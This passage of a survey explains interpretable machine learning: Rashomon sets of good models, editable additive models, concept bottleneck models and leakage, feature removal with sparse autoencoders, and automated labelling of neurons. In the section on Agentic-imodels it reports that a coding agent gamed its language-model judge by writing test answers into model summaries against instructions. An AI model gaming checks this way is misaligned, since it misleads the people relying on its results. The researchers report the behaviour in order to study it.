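Lage and colleagues' method depends on having many accurate models to choose from. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after a film that gives four different accounts of the same murder. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given class that perform about as well as the best one.

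They illustrate it with loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven methods, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, were all between 70% and 74% accurate, and a decision tree with only seven outcomes reached about 72%. But the models used the data differently. Scrambling an external estimate of the applicant's risk increased the loss (a measure of error) by 18% for a set of boosted trees, but by only 1% for a model that adds up separate risk scores.

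Rudin and colleagues also explain why a large Rashomon set tends to include simple models. Suppose that for every complex model there is a simple one within some small distance δ, so that the two behave almost identically. If 50 non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains at least one simple model, so there are at least 50 accurate simple models. The assumption that simple models can closely match complex ones is plausible for tables of noisy data, where the fine detail that a complex model could capture is mostly due to chance, but it is much less plausible for language.

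A user who is given one model at a time has to restate the problem and train again each time they spot a flaw. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck, and propose computing all the near-optimal models in advance so that people can look through them. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) does this for small trees. It scores each tree by its training error plus a penalty for size, and returns every tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the lowest. If the margin is 5% and the lowest score is 0.300, the set contains every tree that scores up to 0.315. Lage and colleagues, by contrast, had only 500 trees, produced with random training settings.

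Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2022) built *TimberTrek*, a tool for browsing such a set, and demonstrated it on 1,365 trees that predict whether a defendant will offend again within two years. Concentric rings show which test comes first in the trees, which comes second, and so on, and users can filter the trees by accuracy, depth or features. Every tree uses prior crimes, and more than half begin with them. Only 33 use neither age nor sex. In a hypothetical example, a data scientist who considers it unfair to use age and sex picks one of the 33 that is simple enough to memorise.

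A conventional training procedure would have returned only one tree, without revealing the other 33. However, removing a feature from a tree does not remove everything that correlates with it, so criminal history may still carry information about age. Two trees with the same overall accuracy can also disagree about particular defendants, so choosing the more readable one can change some people's predictions. Both usage scenarios in the paper are hypothetical, and the paper includes no study of whether people choose better models with the tool or understand the models they choose.

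Computing these sets is becoming easier. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate them for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, recover almost all of a set of trees in most cases, and cut time and memory by orders of magnitude. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the sets to cover several classes of model at once, and finds that a feature's importance can vary substantially between classes. A developer who looks only at trees could therefore misjudge which features matter.

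### Editing one model instead of picking another

Sometimes no model in the set is quite what an expert wants. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present GAM Changer, with which people can redraw parts of a generalised additive model (GAM). Such a model has the form

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

where g is a fixed transformation of the output y, β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that shows how one feature contributes. Since the contributions simply add up, a user can change the curve for temperature and leave the one for heart rate as it was.

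The paper describes a physician who edited a model, trained on data from 26,564 patients, that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis. The temperature curve had a peak in risk at about 96°F that made no physiological sense, so the physician smoothed it out. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, worried that a very sick child with a temperature in that range might go without treatment.

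Response times would not have revealed either problem, because people can follow a curve with a misleading dip as quickly as one without it. Nor would they have revealed the problem in a model the paper cites from earlier research, in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because patients with asthma had received care sooner. The pattern was real in the data, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit could have endangered patients. Finding it took medical knowledge as well as a readable model.

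An edit can also make a model worse. GAM Changer therefore recalculates accuracy after every change, for all patients or for a chosen subgroup, and keeps a history so that users can undo edits. Seven data scientists who tried it found it easy to use. The study did not measure whether edited models lead to better decisions.

### Personalised models and automated judges

In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) used feedback to search automatically through a set of similarly accurate models. They trained 92 GAMs to predict demand for rental bikes, varying the number of features, the detail of the curves and the number of interactions between features. They recruited 108 people with management experience. Those in the personalised group rated the helpfulness of a series of models, and the program converted each rating into a reward of +1 or −1. It chose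 the next model by Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of preferences at random from the current estimates and shows the model that best fits those preferences. Like the rule of Lage and colleagues, this method can choose options whose value is still uncertain.

The 53 people in this group ended up with 44 different models, which Rosenberger and colleagues interpret as a sign that people have different needs. This is weak evidence, since assigning the 92 models at random would also produce about 40 different ones. The consistency of individual users' ratings is better evidence. Personalisation had no measurable benefit. Participants wrote five business insights based on their final model, and these scored 1.82 out of 6 on average, against 1.88 in a control group with randomly chosen models (p = 0.66). The two groups also found their models about equally easy to use. Perhaps all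 92 models were readable enough for such a simple task. Most of the insights only described the plots, so the test may also have missed differences in understanding.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, removed people from the loop. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) repeatedly rewrites a type of regression model. After each change, it receives one score for predictions on 65 datasets and another for interpretability. To measure interpretability, GPT-4o reads a printed summary of the fitted model and answers questions about it, such as what the model predicts for a given input or which input would give a certain output. The score is the share of correct answers. The models are meant to be read by other AI agents when they analyse data, rather than by people.

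Nine runs produced 467 models, some of which combined predictive accuracy and interpretability in ways existing methods did not. One predicted almost as accurately as the best existing method and passed 71% of the interpretability tests, compared with 17% for that method. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but predicted much less accurately. Four data-analysis agents also did 8% to 73% better on a separate benchmark when they had access to a selection of the new models, though another language model did the grading.

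The agent also found ways around the judge. Some models did well on the 43 tests used during the search but much worse on 157 others. Singh and colleagues inspected these models and found that many had test answers written into the printed summary, even though the agent had instructions not to do this. Held-out tests can catch this kind of cheating. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can also bypass an explanation when they predict a model's output. Singh and colleagues reduced that risk by fitting the models to artificial data, about which GPT-4o could know little without the summary.

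In eight of the ten successful models the researchers examined, the agent had also designed the printed summary separately from the model. One summary shows a single slope for a feature, while the model uses a more complicated function. The tests penalise such a simplification only where it leads to a wrong answer to a test question. The summary is therefore an approximation that may fail on other inputs, like a local tree fitted to a neural network. Singh and colleagues did not test whether people find the summaries easier to use.

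## Letting people correct a model's concepts and reasons

The physician who flattened the dip in the sepsis model could edit it directly because each feature had its own curve. A neural network has no such curves, so people who notice that it relies on the wrong thing need another way to change it. They can mark parts of the input that should not matter, correct the concepts that the model uses as an intermediate step, or switch off features inside the network.

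Any of these corrections might change the explanation people see without changing the model's reasoning. One way to check is to test the model on data where the unwanted cue no longer goes with the right answer. A model that still relies on the cue will make mistakes there.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, explain a network's output by its gradient, or sensitivity, for each input feature. A person supplies a mask A, in which Aₙ_d is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

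L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here yₙₖ is 1 if k is the true class of example n and 0 otherwise, ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, xₙ_d is the value of feature d, and the θᵢ are the network's parameters. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises sensitivity to the marked features, and the third keeps the parameters small.

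Suppose a bank trains a simple model on one applicant who repaid a loan, lived in a favoured district and had a high income, with both features coded as 1. Model P gives district a weight of 2 and income a weight of 0.2, and model Q reverses the weights. Both total 2.2, which a logistic function turns into a 90% probability of repayment, so the first term is 0.105 for each model and the labels give no reason to prefer either. A loan officer now marks district as irrelevant. For a two-class model, the sensitivity in the second term is w(1 − 2p), where w is the weight on district and p is the predicted probability. That is −1.6 for P and −0.16 for Q, or 2.56 and about 0.03 after squaring. With λ₁ = 0.04, and leaving out the third term, which is the same for both, the loss is about 0.207 for P and 0.106 for Q, so training will move towards Q.

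The value of λ₁ in this example makes P's first two terms about equal, as Ross and colleagues recommend. Developers usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on held-out data, but those data often contain the same misleading cue. If λ₁ is far too high, the network doesn't learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

In the main test, the researchers added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. After ordinary training, the network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits. The network must have stopped relying on the squares, because their random shades would otherwise have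 misled it.

The number of marks needed depended on how training used them. In a puzzle with small coloured images, two rules fitted the labels equally well, and the network always learned the same one. Switching it to the other rule required marks on about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some marked images. The researchers made all these marks themselves, using their knowledge of how they had built the data. A real annotator would have to notice the cue first, and might struggle to mark inputs that mean nothing on their own, such as single pixels.

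When nobody knows what to mark, Ross and colleagues train one network, automatically mark the inputs it is most sensitive to, and train another that has to avoid them. Repeating this produces several accurate models that use different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits, the second network already matched the ordinary accuracy.

### Turning corrections into training examples

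*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes explanatory interactive learning, in which users correct a model while it is still learning. In each round, its program, CAIPI, picks an unlabelled example that should be informative and shows the user a prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant parts. For each marked part, CAIPI adds several copies of the example to the training data, with that part randomised and the label unchanged. A model that relies on the marked parts will then make mistakes on its training data.

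Because CAIPI changes only the data, it works with any type of model. On photographs of clothing with misleading squares in the corners, a network was 48% accurate without corrections and 82% accurate with one altered copy of each training image. With more copies, it passed the 85% reached with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. In the coloured-image puzzle, however, corrections had little effect on a classifier that spread its weight over many features, and it kept using both rules. A classifier that favours a few features moved towards the rule that the corrections supported.

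The corrections in these experiments came from a simulated user that found every mistake in an explanation and never marked anything wrongly. Teso and Kersting ran a study with 17 students, but the students only watched a model learn and answered questions about whether they trusted it.

CAIPI also depends on LIME to reveal what the model uses. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) repeats a warning that such explanations can be fragile and unfaithful. Ross and colleagues had already found an example when they trained a network on a mixture of flower and tumour measurements. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, which shows that it depended on them. But LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, so someone who saw only that explanation would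 have had no reason to correct the network.

### Changing the model or only its explanation

The effect of a correction depends on whether it is applied to the model or to a separate explainer. In a simulation in *Show or Suppress?* (2021), a penalty on a LIME explainer did not change the model's accuracy on noisy inputs, because LIME runs separately from the model it explains. A penalty on the model itself improved accuracy at first but reduced it when the penalty became too strong.

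Even retraining the network doesn't guarantee that its reasoning has changed. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that one can alter a network so that its explanations match almost any chosen target while its output probabilities stay the same on all the data. A developer could use this to hide a model's reliance on race or sex. For the digits, then, accuracy on images with random squares is much stronger evidence that the correction worked than an explanation that no longer highlights the squares.

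### Building concepts from yes-or-no answers

Marking irrelevant inputs is impractical when a dataset has a thousand columns with obscure names. Hospital records, for example, contain separate codes for each drug and diagnosis, while a doctor thinks in terms of conditions such as anxiety. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) let the user build these concepts from the codes. The user names one code for each concept, and the program proposes others for the user to accept or reject. A concept is present in a record if the record contains at least one of its accepted codes. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the concepts, and the program refits it after each accepted proposal.

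To avoid wasting the user's time, the program first finds the 5% of codes that would most improve predictions. From these it proposes the one the user seems most likely to accept, judging by how often it appears in the same records as codes the user has already accepted or rejected. An insomnia code might improve predictions, but a doctor would probably not accept it as part of "anxiety".

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this on restaurant reviews and on the records of patients with depression, with ten proposals per concept. On the patient data, the learned concepts matched the intended ones 77.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the next best method. But the model predicted which patients would receive a certain type of drug with only 60.6% accuracy, against 67.0% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. The gap was larger for the reviews, at 78.0% against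 93.5%. The user was again simulated, and accepted any feature on a list the researchers had written. Real doctors may disagree or answer inconsistently, and the experiment didn't test how much that would matter.

### Overwriting a concept

Images have no columns that a person could assign to concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore train a neural network to detect concepts that people have labelled in the training images. The model has two stages,

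ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

where x is the image, ĉ is a list of predicted concepts and ŷ is the final output. For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the output is the severity of arthritis. The second stage has no access to the x-ray except through the concepts. A radiologist who thinks that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact can change that value and see what the model would then predict.

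This structure had little effect on accuracy. On x-rays, the best concept model had a typical error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, slightly below the 0.441 of an ordinary network. In a test with 200 bird species and 112 concepts, the best concept model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But a program made these corrections by copying the true values from the dataset, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what a careful expert could achieve.

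*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 705 people. Each person judged ten items, either deciding whether emails were fraudulent or identifying which of two sparrow species each photograph showed. Depending on their group, they had no help, only the model's answer, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts they could change. The model was right on eight of the ten items.

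People who could edit concepts were 83% accurate on both the email and bird tasks. People without help were 76% accurate on emails and 73% on birds. Those who saw only the model's answer were 81% accurate on emails and 79% on birds, and neither figure differed significantly from the editing group's. More than a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the answer-only group (p = 0.049), though people who choose to edit may also be more careful. Excluding them made no difference on emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept such as "time pressure" is present.

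The participants also missed most of the model's errors. For birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones; for emails, they changed 22% and 9%. A simulation in which every correction is right will therefore considerably overestimate the benefit.

People may sometimes edit a model's concepts for reasons other than correcting them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts used only about half of their edits to fix errors, and they made fewer edits as the study went on. The paper suggests that they were using edits to learn how the model behaves.

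### Concept leakage

Koh and colleagues also found that one model got slightly worse when they corrected its concepts. They had trained both stages together and given the final output much more weight than the concepts, so the values the first stage passed on didn't match the concepts' names very well.

One likely cause of such failures is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name does not convey. Suppose a bank's model has a concept "missed a payment", with values from 0 to 1. Among people who did miss a payment, the first stage gives 0.95 to those in favoured districts and 0.85 to everyone else. A reader would take both values to mean "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to infer the district. If a loan officer correctly confirms that an applicant missed a payment by changing 0.85 to 1, the second stage may treat the applicant as someone from a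 favoured district and approve the loan.

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would prevent this trick, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) proposes separate scores for leaked information about the final output and about other concepts. Training the second stage on the true concept labels gives it no extra information to use. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray experiments, models trained this way were the most accurate after all ten concepts were corrected, but slightly less accurate before any correction.

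*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that a model's error can increase as people correct more concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raises the related problem that a model may predict a concept from parts of the input that have nothing to do with the concept's name.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that a model needs some leakage to be accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete, and that people can still correct the concepts as long as their edits leave the leaked information intact. This seems reasonable if the aim is accurate predictions, but it is less satisfactory for understanding the model, since someone who reads the concepts will not see everything the output depends on.

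A more direct test is to give the model false concept values as well as true ones. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), a model that bypasses its concepts should gain less from true values and lose less from false ones. Accuracy alone would not reveal the bypass, because a model can predict both the concepts and the final output well without using the concepts to produce the output.

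### Removing a concept permanently

Overwriting a concept fixes only one prediction, and the model will make the same mistake on the next image. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six people remove unwanted concepts from the model. One dataset contained land birds and water birds, mostly shown against a matching background, so a model could do well by recognising the background. The researchers measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each model handled worst. The first type of model in the table uses 100 to 200 concepts, each represented by image patches, and the second uses 10 to 30 concepts described in words.

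| Version of the model | Image-patch concepts | Word concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| After removing concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| After removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| After removal and CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removing concepts made the model with word concepts perform worse, probably because it had relied so heavily on the background that it had little else to use. Ordinary retraining helped only slightly, because relying on the background still worked for the training photographs. After people removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest", the model began to use "water" and "bamboo" instead.

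CBDebug, the researchers' own method, uses the removed concepts to change the training data. It first measures how strongly each removed concept appears in every photograph. It then shuffles the labels to create a copy of the data in which background and bird are unrelated, and trains a classifier to tell the two versions apart. Each photograph gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

where η is the estimated probability that its combination of background and label came from the shuffled copy. A land bird in front of water is rare in the real data, so η might be 0.8 and its weight 4. A land bird in a forest with η = 0.4 would get a weight of about 0.67. CBDebug also mixes images of unwanted concepts into some of the low-weight photographs without changing their labels.

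The improvement on photographs with unusual backgrounds is evidence that the models' reasoning changed, but it was uneven. The standard deviation for CBDebug with word concepts was 16 percentage points. When a language model chose the concepts instead of people, removal alone cut worst-group accuracy on birds to 2.5%, and CBDebug raised it to 58.3%. On photographs of faces, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

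### Removing features inside a language model

Researchers have built similar concept layers into language models. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) describes a classifier of restaurant and business reviews with a unit for the concept "overpriced". Switching off this unit changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A check by a second language model suggested that most of those reviews did complain about prices, so the unit seems to have roughly matched its label. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to models that generate text, where removing concepts can reduce toxic output.

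These models have to be built with named concepts. For an existing language model, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use features from sparse autoencoders in a method called SHIFT. It starts by estimating how much each feature f contributes to a classifier's answer on a text x:

effect of f = m(x with f set to 0) − m(x)

Here m is the negative log probability of the correct label, so a large positive effect means the classifier needs the feature. Calculating the effect for each feature would take too long, so the researchers approximate it with gradients. A person then looks at the texts that activate each important feature and the tokens it makes more likely, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. The method sets the irrelevant features to zero, and researchers can then retrain the classifier.

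Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels did not indicate whether the classifier was meant to learn profession or gender. The researchers inspected 67 features and removed 55, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

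| Classifier | Agreement with profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An agreement with gender of 50% means that the output is unrelated to gender, so SHIFT removed almost all of the unwanted dependence with 67 human judgements and no new labels. Retraining on the biased data did not restore this dependence, perhaps because the remaining features carried little information about gender. Choosing features by human judgement also worked better than using the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, which gave the worst group an accuracy of only 62.9%. SHIFT did not work with individual neurons, because the researchers could interpret almost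 none of them.

The experiment was an easy case in some respects, because the researchers had created the imbalance themselves and knew that gender was a likely problem when they read the features. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and people cannot use this method to inspect or remove unwanted signals in that part.

Larger models have many more features, so later work has tried to replace the person who judges them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied SHIFT to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters, and used a language model as the judge. This also made a biased classifier more accurate. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated strongly (r = 0.81), so the judge may have added little in this test.

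*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for rarer concepts on the same biographies, and raised the worst group's accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. It chose features by their effect on predictions of gender in balanced, labelled data. This takes much less effort than reading the features, but someone has to know in advance that gender is the problem. A person who reads the features might also notice a shortcut that nobody had thought to label.

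## Describing single neurons and features in words

Marks and colleagues could read the texts that activated each of their 67 features, but a sparse autoencoder for a large language model can have millions of features. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work. The unit they label can be a neuron, which produces one of the numbers in a layer, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. They collect the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, write a short label for what those inputs have in common, and test whether the label predicts the unit's activations on other inputs.

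### Labelling units in image models

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched units in image-recognition networks with a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, from colours to objects. They used images in which most of these concepts were already marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept the strongest 0.5% of its activations and highlighted the parts of the images where these occurred. They then compared the highlighted area M with the area L that belongs to a concept:

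overlap = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The overlap between a unit's highlighted area and a concept's area is the area that both cover, divided by the area that at least one covers. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both areas, the overlap is 400/3,600, or about 11%. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 4%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low, and points out that even the best examples in the paper reach only about 30%. According to Bau and colleagues, a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not how networks compare.

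They also showed people the 15 image regions that activated each unit most and asked whether a label described most of them. Among units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the labels written by people but only 37% of the automatic ones, because the list had few suitable names for simple colours and textures.

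Rotating the last layer's activations, so that each unit became a mixture of the old ones, reduced the number of concepts with a matching unit by 80%. Single units in this layer therefore matched concepts better than arbitrary directions did. Under Elhage and colleagues' argument about rotation, there is no reason to expect the same of single numbers in a language model's residual stream.

Network Dissection can find only the concepts on its list. MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes labels in free text. It represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, and looks for the label d with the highest value of

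log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of highlighted image regions, p(d|E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them as d, and p(d) is the estimated probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. The second term favours specific labels. Suppose people would describe a unit's images as "animals" with a probability of 2% and as "grass near animals" with a probability of 1%, but use the first label for 2% of all units and the second for only 0.001%. With λ = 0.2, the value the researchers used, the scores are −3.1 and −2.3 in natural logarithms, so MILAN prefers "grass near animals".

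The researchers estimated these probabilities from a collection of about 20,000 units, each labelled by three people. On four networks held out of training, MILAN's labels scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity to the human labels, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. MILAN also made mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes and leaving cupcakes out of its label for a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes. People had labelled each unit from the same 15 images MILAN used, so agreement with them could not show whether a label was accurate for other images.

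### Predicting activations from a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to write labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL and to test them. GPT-4 first reads texts together with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a label. It then acts as a simulator, predicting the activation at each token of some texts from the label alone. The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p:

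r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose the real activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0 and the predictions are 0, 1, 7, 0, 0, 0. The averages are 1.67 and 1.33, the top of the fraction is 42.7 and the bottom is 44.9, so the correlation is about 0.95. The simulator missed the weaker activation completely and predicted another where there was none, but the score is high because it got the large peak nearly right.

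OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calculated an average score of 0.160 for a sample of 400 of these neurons. OpenAI could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise the label using the neuron's activations on them.

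### Cheaper tests for sparse-autoencoder features

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced simpler tests. In detection, a language model is given a label and a few texts and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. With Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 texts per feature, scoring 100,000 features costs $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and about $3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation.

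Both tests can use balanced accuracy, the average of a scorer's accuracy on activating examples and its accuracy on non-activating examples. If a scorer correctly judges 40 of 50 activating examples and 14 of 20 non-activating ones, its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The median accuracy in Paulo and colleagues' experiments was about 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. Sparse-autoencoder features scored significantly higher than neurons.

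A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. For one feature, the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The feature activated on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because…". The scorer identified the verb when it was marked, but could not use the label to predict which sentences would activate the feature.

Newer scores are not much higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports medians of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports average detection scores between 0.66 and 0.69 for features of Pythia-160M, depending on the source of the texts, and average simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71. Its detection score is the chance that the scorer ranks an activating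 text above a non-activating one, so it isn't directly comparable with accuracy. The simulation scores are far above the 0.160 for GPT-2's neurons, but the models, units and texts all differ.

### How automatic labels compare with human ones

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. The gap seems to be smaller for sparse-autoencoder features. The research group EleutherAI compared language models' labels for 350 features with one researcher's labels for 35, and found similar scores. The comparison is imprecise because there were so few human labels, and the researcher may not have written them to do well on detection and fuzzing.

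Other studies compared automated judges with human ones. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 texts, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation). The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. In *C²R* (2026), three people did the same prediction task as GPT-5-mini for 30 features. The model's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74. Judges can therefore agree on most individual texts and still disagree somewhat about which labels are best.

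These results support using a language model in place of human judges, at least on similar texts. They don't show that a label is true of its unit in general, because people and models given the same unrepresentative texts can make the same mistake.

### High-scoring labels that fail stricter tests

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of Bills and colleagues' labels, all with scores of at least 0.8, on texts chosen to expose errors. They asked GPT-3.5 for words and phrases that each label covered, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron, and checked whether the label covered them.

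The neurons activated on only 64% of the examples that their labels covered (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence, but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, the original score was almost uncorrelated with performance on the new test (r = −0.1), although all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

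Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can score well. Bills and colleagues calculated each score on ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest texts all contain "2000", so the mistake can show only if a random text contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random texts will is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would usually get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

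Even a correct label would not show that the model uses the neuron or feature. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced some neurons' activations with the ones from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons supply the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, while neurons whose measured activations correlated with the relevant words had much more. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that neurons are the wrong unit for many concepts.

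Labels can also be vague. More than 30% of Bills and colleagues' labels contain the phrase "related to". Similar wording in the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, where the stakes are high. This would make labels easier to test, but fewer people could read them.

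Newer labels can be just as vague. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows a feature that activates on phrases such as "said in a statement". Its label, which begins "Structural elements in discourse" and also mentions speech attribution and prepositional phrases, still scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tries to filter out vague labels by telling a language model to be wary of ones like "things" or "important words".

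### What the strongest examples hide

Labels based on a unit's strongest activations often fail to describe its weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples were all about buffers, such as physical barriers or chemical buffers. A label based on these examples scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range of activations also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and a label based on them scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection. The feature apparently responded partly to the spelling, which the top examples did not show.

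A wider sample can also hide a pattern. For another feature, the top examples produced a clear label about food, which scored 0.89 on both tests. A sample from the whole range produced a label about prepositions and possession, which scored little better than guessing. Sampling widely worked better on average, but the label may need to describe strong and weak activations separately. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups documents by how strongly they activate a feature, including some that don't activate it at all. It then tests whether a model can use the label to put other documents into the right groups.

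The choice of non-activating texts matters too. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but random texts rarely contain the word, so they rarely expose the error. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, but the top examples would not reveal this if they happened to contain only "don't". EleutherAI suggests testing labels on texts that activate similar features, which are more likely to include near misses.

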